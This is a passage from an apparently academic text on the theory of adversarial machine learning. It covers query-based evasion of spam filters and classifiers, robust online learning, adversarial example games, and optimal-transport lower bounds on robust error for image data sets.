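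The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and she can query the filter on any other message. Lowd and Meek call a set of classifiers *ACRE learnable* (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if some algorithm always finds an evading message of minimum cost with polynomially many queries. The polynomial may depend on the number of features d and on the space needed to write down the classifier and the two starting messages. The set is ACRE 2-learnable if the algorithm finds an evading message whose cost is at most twice the minimum, and likewise for other factors. Unlike PAC learning, this definition involves no distribution over inputs, and the attacker can evade the filter without learning most of the decision boundary.

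The number of queries depends heavily on the type of classifier. Suppose a filter on d yes-or-no features lets through exactly two messages, and the spammer knows only the one she likes less. Nearly every query returns "blocked", so she may have to try almost all 2^d messages to find the other. If the filter blocks a message exactly when it has a certain combination of features, she can start from a blocked message and find the combination with d queries. She flips one feature at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and the filter lets the message through whenever the flipped feature belongs to the combination.

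### Binary search and linear filters

When features are continuous, an attacker can find a point on the boundary by binary search. Suppose she knows one blocked input and one permitted input, 16 units apart. She queries the midpoint and keeps the half of the segment whose ends have different labels, since the boundary must cross it. After q queries, the remaining segment has length 16/2^q. Eleven queries are enough to locate a boundary point to within 0.01, and ten more shrink the error about a thousandfold. In general, if the two inputs are a distance L apart, she needs ⌈log₂(L/η)⌉ queries to locate a boundary point to within η.

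If the attacker wants relative precision, she splits the range of possible costs at its geometric mean. Suppose the minimal cost along some direction lies between 1 and 1,024. Her first query is at a cost of 32, and she can find the minimum to within 1% in ten queries.

Lowd and Meek used such searches to show that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + τ)-learnable for every τ > 0. The attacker only has to change one feature, the one with the largest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ, because changing it moves the score most per unit of cost. To find it, she changes the blocked message into the permitted one feature by feature until the label flips, which takes at most d queries. A binary search on the feature that flipped the label brings her close to the boundary. From there, she measures how far she has to move along each of the other features to cross it, since a shorter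 distance means a larger weight.

With yes-or-no features, the attacker can't approach the boundary gradually, and even finding out which features matter may be intractable. Suppose one feature has weight 0.5, while the threshold and all other weights are whole numbers. This feature can change the label only if some subset of the other weights adds up exactly to the threshold. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

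Lowd and Meek nevertheless proved that these classifiers are ACRE 2-learnable when all changes are weighted equally. Their attacker starts from a permitted message and reduces the number of changes in it by undoing any single change, or replacing any two with one new change, if the message still gets through.

The spam filter in the earlier example blocks totals of zero or more. The spammer's message totals 4, and she can lower that by adding five words: "agenda" (−2), "invoice" (−1.5), "regards" (−1), "minutes" (−1) and "Tuesday" (−0.5). She doesn't know these weights, but she knows that the message gets through with all five words. She tries removing them one at a time. The message is blocked without "agenda" but gets through without "invoice", and after that she can't remove any of the other three. She now has four added words and starts trying swaps. On her tenth query overall, she replaces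 "regards" and "Tuesday" with "invoice", and the message gets through with three added words, the minimum.

To prove the general case, suppose the procedure stops at n changes although m would be enough, with n > 2m, and assume for simplicity that the two sets don't overlap. Let B be the reduction in score that the message needs. The best of the m changes contributes at least B/m. Undoing any one of the n changes gets the message blocked, so the remaining n − 1 contribute less than B in total. They include m separate pairs, at least one of which must contribute less than B/m. Replacing that pair with the best of the m changes would have worked, so the procedure would not have stopped.

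Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They ran it 1,000 times for each filter and word list.

| Words the spammer could use | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
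| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

The cost never exceeded 1.5 times the minimum, below the guaranteed factor of two. But these figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a first feature that changed the label, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek suggest she could start again from a different pair of messages. Ten thousand test emails are also a lot to disguise one advertisement, though the algorithm was designed to be easy to analyze, not to save queries.

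### Evading a classifier without reconstructing it

The attack on continuous linear filters estimates every weight and so comes close to copying the classifier. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed that an attacker can evade a much larger family of classifiers without reconstructing them. A classifier is *convex-inducing* if either the inputs it blocks or the inputs it permits form a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Linear classifiers are convex-inducing, as are anomaly detectors that permit everything inside a sphere.

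Suppose the blocked region is convex and every feature costs the same to change. The inputs with cost at most C form a diamond-shaped body around xᵃ with 2d corners, each of which changes a single feature by C. The attacker queries the corners. If the classifier blocks all of them, convexity implies that it blocks everything between them, so the minimal cost is at least C. If it allows any corner, the minimal cost is at most C. A binary search over C therefore needs at most 2d queries per step. With 100 features and the earlier range of 1 to 1,024, the attacker gets within 1% of the minimal cost in at most 2,000 queries. For b steps of binary search, a refined version needs on the order of b + d·√b queries, and every algorithm needs at least the larger of b and d.

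These answers leave most of the boundary unknown, so many different classifiers are consistent with them. To reconstruct the classifier, the attacker would have to keep querying until the remaining candidates agreed almost everywhere, which takes a number of queries exponential in d for a general convex region. To evade the classifier, she needs only one input that is permitted and nearly optimal for her under every remaining candidate.

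How much she saves depends on how she measures cost. For Euclidean distance, Nelson and colleagues proved that getting within a factor 1 + τ of the minimum can require

((1 + τ)² / ((1 + τ)² − 1))^((d−2)/2)

queries when the blocked region is convex. With 100 features, this is about 1.3 million queries for a factor of two and more than 10³⁷ for a factor of 1.1. A Euclidean ball has no corners, so the attacker must probe it in a huge number of directions before she can rule out a small gap in the blocked region. If the permitted region is convex instead, a randomized algorithm works for both kinds of cost, but it needs on the order of d⁵ queries, or 10¹⁰ for 100 features, even ignoring logarithmic factors.

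A real attacker faces further obstacles. Each query has to be an actual email or file with the desired features, and the classifier may change while she is probing it. Queries clustered around one blocked message also make it easy to guess what she wants to send.

### Half of full-access performance

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, count the queries needed to attack a whole distribution of inputs. Their attacker makes q queries, then loses access to the classifier and must commit to a rule for altering every possible input by at most r. If an attacker with full access could reach a robust risk of 40%, under the error-region definition, the attacker with q queries must make the classifier wrong on at least 20% of inputs to succeed. The *query complexity* is the smallest q with which some attacker reaches half of the full-access risk, with probability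 at least 99% over the training sample.

This attacker has unlimited computation and knows the distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm. She lacks only the training sample and any random choices made during training. With these, she could train an identical classifier and would need no queries. The query complexity therefore depends on how uncertain she is about the outcome of training.

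A counting argument makes this precise. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can end up in at most 2^q different situations, so she chooses among at most 2^q rules. Suppose no single rule succeeds against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced, weighted by their probability. All her rules together then cover at most a share s·2^q. This must be at least 0.99, so

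q ≥ log₂(0.99/s).

If each rule works against only one classifier in a million, she needs at least 20 queries.

Nearest-neighbor classification, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, produces a lot of uncertainty. Głuch and Urbanke analyzed it on two parallel line segments of length m, one for each class, with about 2m training examples. An attacker who can move inputs by up to a tenth of the distance between the segments needs on the order of m queries to reach some fixed share of the performance she would have with full access to the classifier. That share may be more than half. The boundary at any place depends only on the training examples nearby, so by querying one stretch she learns almost nothing about distant ones. If the defender had fitted a straight line to the same data, she could locate it with two binary searches, however large m was.

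Their other main example has two classes on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in d dimensions. In other researchers' earlier experiments, a network with quadratic activations learned this task in 500 dimensions with an estimated error of 10⁻²⁰. An attacker with full access and a budget of about 0.18 could still make it wrong half the time. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, so Głuch and Urbanke expect about d² queries to be enough to attack it. They proved a lower bound of order d on the number of queries, but only for a simplified model in which the errors form one randomly oriented cap on a sphere. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack.

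High accuracy can also increase the query complexity. Suppose the classifier's error rate is at most e, its robust risk is at least R, and each point near the data has probability at most C·e of being misclassified, over the randomness of training. The attacker then needs at least log₂(R/(3Ce)) queries. Without the last condition, training could always produce errors in the same place, and the attacker could aim there without making any queries. The bound grows very slowly with accuracy. Even with e = 10⁻²⁰, R = 1/2 and C = 1, it is only 64 queries.

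A defender can add uncertainty deliberately by randomizing the classifier. Głuch and Urbanke describe a method that at most doubles the error rate and guarantees a query complexity of order w/(r·√d), where w is the separation between the classes. For d = 3,072, guaranteeing 100 queries requires r to be below about w/5,500, ignoring the constant. Randomizing can reduce accuracy in other models too. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an analysis in which the defender's best policy tended to be either to randomize uniformly, without regard to accuracy, or not to randomize at all.

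### How many attacks can succeed

So far the defender has kept the same classifier. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021), she can update it after every successful attack. She doesn't know the perturbation set U, so she can't run RERM as in the previous section. Inputs arrive from D one at a time, and an attacker who knows U and the current classifier replaces each x with some x′ in U(x). Whenever the classifier mislabels x′, the defender learns the correct label.

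The total number of successful attacks depends on the *Littlestone dimension*, a quantity from online learning, where a learner predicts labels one by one and the inputs need not come from any distribution. Its definition uses a binary tree with an input at each node and two branches below it, labeled +1 and −1. A class H shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some classifier in H gives the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension M of H is the depth of the deepest complete tree that H shatters. It is at least as large as the VC dimension, because the inputs in the tree may depend on earlier labels.

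An opponent can force any deterministic learner to make M mistakes by moving down the tree and always declaring the label the learner did not predict. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than M. It keeps all classifiers in H that fit the labels so far, and for each new input divides them into those that output +1 and those that output −1. It predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension M, since H would then shatter a tree of depth M + 1. After a mistake, the remaining group therefore has dimension at most M − 1.

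Montasser and colleagues apply this bound to attacks. Suppose some classifier in H has zero robust risk. It labels every x′ correctly, so the successful attacks are mistakes on a sequence of examples consistent with a member of H. A defender who uses Littlestone's algorithm therefore faces at most M successful attacks, whatever U is and however the attacker chooses x′.

This is a strong guarantee, but it depends on realizability. If every classifier in H has a robust risk of at least 5%, a capable attacker can keep succeeding indefinitely. The algorithm also has to compare the Littlestone dimensions of changing sets of classifiers, which may take far more computation than is available.

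Threshold classifiers are the standard hard case. Suppose inputs are numbered from 0 to 1,024, and the correct labels are +1 up to one of 1,024 possible cut-offs and −1 after it. The data contain only the two end points, but the attacker can move either one as far as the true cut-off, so even a defender who knows the data perfectly doesn't know where the cut-off is. If she always places her own cut-off in the middle of the remaining range, each successful attack at least halves that range, so at most ten attacks succeed. For n thresholds, the Littlestone dimension is log₂ n, rounded down. Montasser and colleagues proved that for any defender there is a perturbation set and an attacker who succeeds about half that many times.

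A class of thresholds has VC dimension 1 however many thresholds it contains. If the cut-off can be any real number, the Littlestone dimension is infinite and there is no limit to how many attacks may succeed. The same is true of half-spaces, although a learner that knows U can learn both classes robustly from random examples.

### Training against an attack oracle

A defender who wants a robust classifier before releasing it can simulate the attacks. Montasser and colleagues assume she has a *perfect attack oracle*, which takes a classifier and a labeled example and either returns an x′ in U(x) that the classifier misclassifies or certifies that none exists. She goes through her N training examples repeatedly and passes each successful attack to an online learner, until the oracle finds no more. The learner makes at most M mistakes, so the process ends after about N·M oracle calls. A sample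 of order (M + log(1/δ))/ε is enough for a robust risk of at most ε with probability 1 − δ.

This procedure resembles adversarial training, with an exact attack in place of PGD and an online learner in place of gradient descent. Montasser and colleagues also give a more complicated algorithm. Its sample size depends only on the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension, but its number of oracle calls is exponential in these quantities. Some dependence on M is unavoidable. Thresholds require on the order of M calls, and no class of infinite Littlestone dimension is robustly learnable in this way.

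If no classifier in H is perfectly robust, their simpler algorithm guarantees only a robust risk of at most twice the lowest in H, plus ε. If the lowest is 40%, the bound is 80% plus ε. They can remove the factor of two, but the number of oracle calls then grows exponentially with the sample size.

Nobody has a perfect oracle for a large network. With an imperfect attacker such as PGD, the defender can stop at the first classifier that survives many attacks in a row. Suppose M = 10 and she wants attacks to succeed at most 1% of the time, with 95% confidence. A classifier that the attacker fools more than 1% of the time survives 540 consecutive attacks with probability below 0.45%. She goes through at most 11 classifiers, so the chance that any classifier above the 1% limit survives is below 5%, and she needs at most 5,940 attacks. The guarantee covers only the attacker she trained against,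 and only if that attacker doesn't adapt. A stronger attack on the same U(x) may succeed much more often.

### Random counterexamples

A successful attack can teach a learner as much as many random examples. If a classifier errs on one input in a million, a learner who draws random examples needs about a million to find an error, whereas an attacker can supply one immediately. Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much this helps when each counterexample is drawn at random from the classifier's errors, in proportion to their probability under D.

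For a class of VC dimension k, about k such counterexamples are enough to find a second classifier that is right on at least half of the first one's errors. If the learner knew where to use the second classifier, she could halve the error rate with every batch and reach an error rate of ε after about k·log₂(1/ε) counterexamples. She doesn't, so Głuch and Urbanke combine the classifiers in a vote. They cap the vote totals so that wrong answers can still be reversed, and they request extra counterexamples to protect regions that are already correct.

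Their method needs on the order of k·log⁹(1/ε) counterexamples, compared with k/ε random examples in ordinary PAC learning. This is an exponential improvement as ε shrinks, but because of the ninth power, the new bound is smaller only for ε below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, ignoring constants. Głuch and Urbanke think the true number is close to k·log(1/ε). For k = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that would be about 200 counterexamples, compared with ten million random examples.

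Real attackers usually look for the nearest error or the one with the highest loss, so their adversarial examples may all come from a small part of the error region. The theorem therefore guarantees only that, with probability at least 2/3, either the defender ends up with an error rate of at most ε or the attacker's examples were at some point not distributed like random errors. In the first case, robust risk can still be high in a concentrated space, because the guarantee covers only ordinary error. In the second, the examples have some pattern that a detector might pick up, but the theorem doesn't provide the detector.

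### Queries around the training examples

Under the error-region definition, random examples alone can leave a learner unable to defend against an attacker who flips a single bit of the input. Gourdeau studied whether the learner can overcome this by also asking about points near its training examples. A *local membership query* returns the true label of a chosen nearby point. In a *local equivalence query*, the learner proposes a classifier and is told whether it agrees with the true function everywhere within distance λ of a training example. If it doesn't, the learner receives a point where the two differ.

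Membership queries, which return the labels of single points, often give a learner too little information. Suppose the true function outputs 1 on exactly one string of 100 bits, and the attacker can flip ten bits. About 19 trillion strings lie within ten flips of a training example, and a learner using membership queries may have to check almost all of them. With an equivalence query, the learner proposes the function that always outputs 0 and receives either confirmation or the one string where it is wrong. For conjunctions on uniformly random strings, Gourdeau proved that a learner with membership queries needs a number of examples and queries exponential in r, the number of bits the attacker can flip.

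Equivalence queries help only if their radius λ is at least the attacker's radius r. In the earlier example, two functions output the first and second bits of a string, and the two bits are always equal in the data. The attacker can flip one bit, so r = 1. With λ = 0, a query checks only the training example itself, where both functions agree. With λ = 1, a learner who proposes the wrong function receives a string on which the two differ, so she learns which one is correct. According to *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, robust learning without assumptions on the distribution remains impossible for a wide variety of classes when λ < r, however many examples the learner has. When λ = r, she can reach zero robust risk on her training sample, and online mistake bounds give an upper limit on the number of queries she needs.

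In practice, an attack algorithm could search for the disagreement, but someone would still have to supply the true label of the altered input.

Half-spaces on real-valued inputs again have no finite bound, because two boundaries can be arbitrarily close together. Gourdeau therefore limits the attacker's precision: a counterexample counts only if the proposed classifier is wrong throughout a small ball around it. In one dimension, a range of 16 and a precision of 0.01 give roughly 1,600 distinguishable cut-offs. A learner who halves the remaining range each time needs about ten counterexamples to find the right one.

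## Attacking every classifier in a class: games, entropy and Bayes error

An attacker who can neither inspect nor query the target may still know what kind of classifier it is, for instance a ResNet-18 trained on data like her own. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) asked how she should alter her inputs when the target could be any member of a known hypothesis class F. She has a reference data set similar to the target's training data and can train classifiers from F. They proposed that she play a game against the best classifier in F. The altered inputs that win this game are those whose labels are hardest to predict with a classifier from F.

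### The game and the order of play

The attacker chooses a *generator* g, a function that takes an example (x, y) and a random number z and returns a point in U(x). A classifier f outputs a probability for each class, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The attacker solves

max over g of min over f in F of E[ ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ].

The inner minimum is the lowest loss that any classifier in F has on the altered inputs. If the whole problem has value V, every classifier in F has an expected loss of at least V on the best generator's inputs. This objective is pessimistic, but an attacker who knows only F can't rule out that the target is the classifier with the lowest loss.

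Swapping the max and the min gives the defender's problem, in which the defender chooses the classifier first and the attacker adapts to it. The value stays the same or rises, because the attacker now knows the classifier when she chooses her attack.

Suppose there are three classes with one input each, all equally likely, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The budget is r = 0.55. The attacker can move any two inputs to their midpoint, each a distance of 0.5, but she can't bring all three together, because the center is 0.577 from each corner.

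| Who commits first | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|
| The attacker, without randomness | 1/3 |
| The attacker, with randomness | 1/2 |
| A classifier that may randomize | 1/2 |
| A classifier that outputs a fixed label at each point | 2/3 |

Without randomness, the attacker can move two inputs to the same point, and the classifier errs on one of them. If she instead flips a coin to send each input to one of its two nearest midpoints, every midpoint has two equally likely labels, and any classifier is wrong half the time. A deterministic classifier chosen before the attack can classify only one input correctly under every attack, since any two inputs share a midpoint. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels at each midpoint is right half the time whatever the attacker does. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class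 Classification*, use this kind of three-way conflict to separate deterministic classifiers from randomized ones.

In the example, the order stops mattering once both sides may randomize. Bose and colleagues proved a general version, in which max and min can trade places under four conditions:

- the loss is convex in the classifier's output, like cross-entropy or squared error;
- the distance that defines the budget is convex, as every norm is;
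- the attacker may use any measurable generator that respects the budget;
- F is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members.

The proof replaces the generator with the distribution p_g of altered examples that it produces. The expected loss is linear in p_g and convex in f. The attacker can reach any mixture of two achievable distributions by using z to choose between their generators, so the set of achievable distributions is convex. The set is also compact, so Fan's minimax theorem lets us swap the minimum and maximum. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

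The class of all measurable functions and the class of linear classifiers on fixed features both satisfy the fourth condition. Classifiers with fixed labels fail it because the average of two such classifiers is usually a probability, not a label. This is why the last row of the table differs from the two above it.

Other changes to the game can make randomness necessary. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that if the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs, no deterministic classifier and deterministic attack are best responses to each other. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that a learner gains nothing from randomizing when there is no attacker.

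### The attacker maximizes F-entropy

For a fixed generator, the inner minimum depends only on the distribution of altered examples. Bose and colleagues call it the *F-entropy* of that distribution:

H_F(p) = min over f in F of E[ −ln f(x)_y ],

where (x, y) follows p and f(x)_y is the probability that f gives to the label y. Substituting this into the game turns the attacker's problem into

max over g of H_F(p_g).

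The attacker therefore looks for the distribution within her budget that F predicts worst.

If F₁ is contained in F₂, then H_F₁(p) ≥ H_F₂(p), because a minimum over more classifiers can only be lower. A vaguer idea of the target thus weakens the attacker's guarantee. When F contains every function, the classifier can choose its probabilities separately at each x. If the labels at x have probabilities p(y|x) and the classifier outputs q(y|x), its expected loss there is

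−Σ p(y|x)·ln p(y|x) + Σ p(y|x)·ln( p(y|x)/q(y|x) ).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The best classifier therefore outputs the true probabilities. Averaging the first sum over x gives the conditional entropy of the label, which is the uncertainty that remains after seeing x, even with unlimited computation.

Bose and colleagues' formula for this entropy omits the minus sign. Without it, the quantity is never positive and is highest when the inputs determine their labels completely, so an attacker who maximized it would avoid creating any ambiguity. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the correct sign in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, where they call the same quantity "predictive conditional V-entropy".

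Suppose four equally likely points lie on a line, with positives at 0 and 3, negatives at 1 and 6, and r = 0.5. The attacker can move the inputs at 0 and 1 to 0.5. No other positive and negative are close enough to meet. Half of the altered inputs now lie at 0.5, where both labels are equally likely, and the other half still determine their labels. The label's entropy at 0.5 is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for entropy in natural logarithms), and it is zero elsewhere. The conditional entropy is therefore half of ln 2, or 0.35 nats.

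If F contains only logistic classifiers, which pass a linear score through a sigmoid, both figures are higher:

| Classifiers in F | F-entropy of the unaltered data | F-entropy after the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.35 |
| Logistic | 0.59 | 0.67 |

A logistic classifier can't fit labels that alternate along the line, so it does badly even without an attack. After the attack, its loss is only slightly below 0.69, the loss of a classifier that ignores the input. But a higher F-entropy does not necessarily mean more errors. The best single threshold on the line misclassifies one input in four both before and after the attack.

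An attacker who faces a limited class can therefore succeed without making the label ambiguous. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which determines its label as fully as the plain text does. The conditional entropy is the same, but the message gives a classifier that can't decrypt it little help in predicting the label. They also show that a sample is enough to estimate how much an input helps a class predict the label. The error of the estimate is at most four times a Rademacher complexity plus a term that shrinks like 1/√N, so a richer class may need a larger sample.

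### The best attack on all linear classifiers

The game has a closed-form solution for two classes and linear classifiers w·x under logistic loss. If the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget, the best classifier is

w\* = argmin over w of E[ ln(1 + exp(−y·w·x + r·‖w‖₁)) ],

and, provided no entry of w\* is zero, the best generator is

g\*(x, y) = x − y·r·sign(w\*).

The attacker's best move against a known linear classifier has the same form, but uses the target's own weights. Here she doesn't know them, so she uses w\*, the weights of the most robust classifier in the class. This hurts the other classifiers too. If the data shifted by g\* are held fixed, the ordinary logistic loss on them has the same gradient at w\* as the robust loss above, which is zero. Because the logistic loss is convex in w, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss on the shifted data than w\* does.

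This generator needs no randomness and moves every input of a class by the same vector. Bose and colleagues explain that linear classifiers depend mostly on the mean of each class, so the attack brings the two means closer together. In the four-point example, with a constant term in the classifier, the positives move right by 0.5, which takes their mean from 1.5 to 2, and the negatives move left by 0.5, which takes their mean from 3.5 to 3.

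The best attack depends on the class of classifiers. On a toy data set of two interlocking crescents, Bose and colleagues found that the best attack on linear classifiers again moved each crescent as a block, while the best attack on classifiers with polynomial features pushed the tips of the crescents together. The F-entropy after the attack was lower for the richer classes, as the theory requires.

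### The least error of any classifier

If the game uses the zero-one loss instead of cross-entropy and F is unrestricted, its value is the lowest robust risk any classifier can have. This value is often called the adversarial Bayes error, because without an attacker it is the Bayes error. It uses the original-label definition of an attack, and more data or a better architecture cannot reduce it.

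For two classes, a theorem of Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, expresses this error through optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Let p₊ and p₋ be the input distributions of two equally likely classes. A *coupling* pairs them off, so that each pair consists of an x drawn from p₊ and an x′ drawn from p₋. Pairs within distance 2r cost nothing, and all others cost 1. Let D_r be the lowest achievable average cost:

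D_r = min over couplings of P[ d(x, x′) > 2r ].

The least robust risk of any classifier is then

(1 − D_r)/2.

At r = 0, D_r is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes error.

The lower bound comes from pairing inputs that have different labels. If the two inputs in a pair, x and x′, are within 2r of each other, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, where any classifier must give them the same label and so gets one wrong. A fraction 1 − D_r of the pairs are this close, so every classifier has an error rate of at least (1 − D_r)/2 under attack.

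To show that some classifier achieves the bound, Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, use Strassen's theorem. It implies that D_r is also the largest value of

p₊(A) − p₋(A_2r)

over closed sets A, where A_2r contains every point within 2r of A. For a set A that attains this value, let the classifier output +1 within distance r of A and −1 elsewhere. The attacker can't move a positive in A out of the +1 region, and she can move a negative into it only from A_2r. The robust risk is therefore at most (1 − p₊(A) + p₋(A_2r))/2, which equals (1 − D_r)/2.

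In the four-point example, the optimal coupling pairs 0 with 1 and 3 with 6. The first pair has cost 0 and the second has cost 1, so D_r = 1/2 and every classifier errs on at least 1/4 of inputs. The set A = {3} gives a classifier that errs on exactly 1/4. It outputs +1 between 2.5 and 3.5 and −1 elsewhere, and it is wrong only on the input at 0.

With two classes, the order of play does not matter for the zero-one loss, even though that loss is not convex. Frank and Niles-Weed proved this using the consistent loss from the earlier discussion of surrogates in training. This surrogate is never below the zero-one loss, and on any fixed distribution its lowest risk equals the lowest error rate. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) gives an exchange theorem for such surrogates, which, combined with these two properties, implies that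 the zero-one values for the two orders of play are equal. An attacker who commits to the best attack in advance can therefore force the same minimum error rate on every classifier as an attacker who sees the classifier first.

The same work shows that if a pair of altered class distributions is worst for the exponential loss, it is also worst for every other loss the work covers. One attack can therefore be optimal for several losses at once. For example, the merger at 0.5 maximizes both the least error and the conditional entropy.

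### Features that only an ordinary classifier can use

Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the case of two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. The attacker's best strategy is to shift each class towards the other by a fixed vector, and the best classifier is linear. If the coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1 and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of r, she reduces each positive entry of μ by r, or to zero if it is smaller than r. The lowest possible robust risk is then Φ(−α), where α is the length of the remaining vector.

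Suppose one coordinate of μ is 2 and a hundred others are 0.3. Without an attack, the best classifier uses all of them and errs on 0.016% of inputs, but its robust risk against an attacker with r = 0.3 is 17%. This attacker can erase the hundred small differences and reduce the large one to 1.7, so the lowest possible robust risk is 4.5%. A classifier that uses only the large coordinate achieves this, but it errs on 2.3% of unaltered inputs. In this example, even a learner who knows the distribution exactly must choose between accuracy and robustness.

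When the learner must estimate μ from examples, the same approach gives the lowest loss that any learning rule can achieve for each sample size. This closes the logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds in the Gaussian model of *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

The best classifier can also change abruptly as the budget r grows. Pydi and Jog point out that for two Gaussians on a line with equal variances, the best classifier is a threshold until r reaches half the distance between the means. Beyond that, it gives every input the same label.

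### Bounds on image data

For a data set with n images in each of two classes, finding D_r is a matching problem. An evaluator computes all distances between images of different classes, marks the pairs within 2r of each other, and finds the largest set of marked pairs in which no image appears twice. If this set contains m pairs, the least error is m/(2n).

Bhagoji and colleagues applied this in 2019 to classes 3 and 7 of three data sets, with 2,000 training images per class. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the bound stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2 (51/255) on a scale from 0 to 1, while defenses of the time had shown robust classification only up to 0.1. With Euclidean budgets, adversarially trained networks did worse than the bound, and training stopped converging beyond 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet an attacker needed a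 much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two to reduce the best classifier to guessing, so its classes were better separated.

Pydi and Jog obtained similar results for classes 3 and 5. On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error was zero for ℓ∞ budgets up to 40/255, five times the usual 8/255.

A bound of zero guarantees only that some classifier is robust on these particular images, perhaps by memorizing them. A classifier can fit accidents of the sample, so on average the least error on a sample is no higher than the least error on the distribution it came from. Pydi and Jog therefore also replaced each image with a Gaussian cloud, as some training methods do when they add noise. When each cloud's standard deviation was half the average distance between images of the two classes, the least error on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 3 was at least 25%, compared with zero for the raw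 images. The true overlap between classes of natural images probably lies between these cases, but neither calculation shows where.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives related bounds from the high-dimensional geometry of each class. Bounds of this kind can be positive even for a classifier that makes no ordinary errors, unlike the concentration results for error regions.

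*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) gives the cross-entropy counterpart. Let q_v be the lowest probability that a classifier gives to the correct label of example v anywhere in v's perturbation set. If the attacker can perturb two examples with different labels into the same input, their values of q add up to at most 1. Minimizing −Σ p_v·ln q_v under these constraints, where p_v is the probability of example v, gives the lowest robust cross-entropy of any classifier. By the exchange theorem, this is also the highest conditional entropy that an attacker can create.

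Suppose a positive at 0 lies between negatives at −1 and 1, all equally likely, with r = 0.5. The best values are q = 1/3 for the positive and 2/3 for each negative, which gives a loss of 0.64. The attacker achieves this loss if she moves the negatives to −0.5 and 0.5 and sends the positive to either point with equal probability. If she always sent the positive to the same side, the entropy would be only 0.46.

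On image data, adversarially trained networks came closer to the optimal cross-entropy than to the optimal error rate. Training on cross-entropy as a surrogate for error therefore explains only part of the gap in error rate, because the networks also failed to reach the optimal cross-entropy. For some budgets, using the optimal probabilities as training labels improved both the fit and the performance on new images.

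### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the least error no longer depends only on which pairs of examples the attacker can merge. In the triangle example, she can merge the same pairs at r = 0.55 and at r = 0.6. But the least error rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because at r = 0.6 she can also bring all three inputs to the center.

Dai and colleagues therefore record every set of examples from different classes that the attacker can bring to a single point. The minimum error is one minus the maximum of Σ p_v·q_v, subject to the q values in each such set adding up to at most 1. This is a linear program, and its solution generally requires a randomized classifier. With two classes, some solution has every q equal to 0 or 1, so a deterministic classifier is enough. With more classes, finding the best deterministic classifier is NP-hard.

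The number of conflicting sets can be very large, but most had no effect on the bound at small budgets. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with a Euclidean budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting sets of four, and leaving them all out did not change the bound.

The gap between trained networks and the best possible classifier was wider than with two classes. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships, the error under attack of a network trained with TRADES never fell much below 60%, even at a budget where the least error was close to zero. Dai and colleagues also looked at models with a proof of robustness, the best of which had a guaranteed error on CIFAR-10 of at most 60% at a Euclidean budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2, though the least error was zero at both. Overlap between the classes therefore cannot explain these failures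 on the training images. The cause must lie in which classifiers the networks can represent, in how training searches among them, or, for the certified models, in the looseness of the proofs.

Later work has focused on computation and generality. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024) studies the multiclass problem using classifiers that output probabilities, because the set of classifiers that assign each input a single label is not convex. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the multiclass bounds beyond the zero-one loss.

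### The game with neural networks

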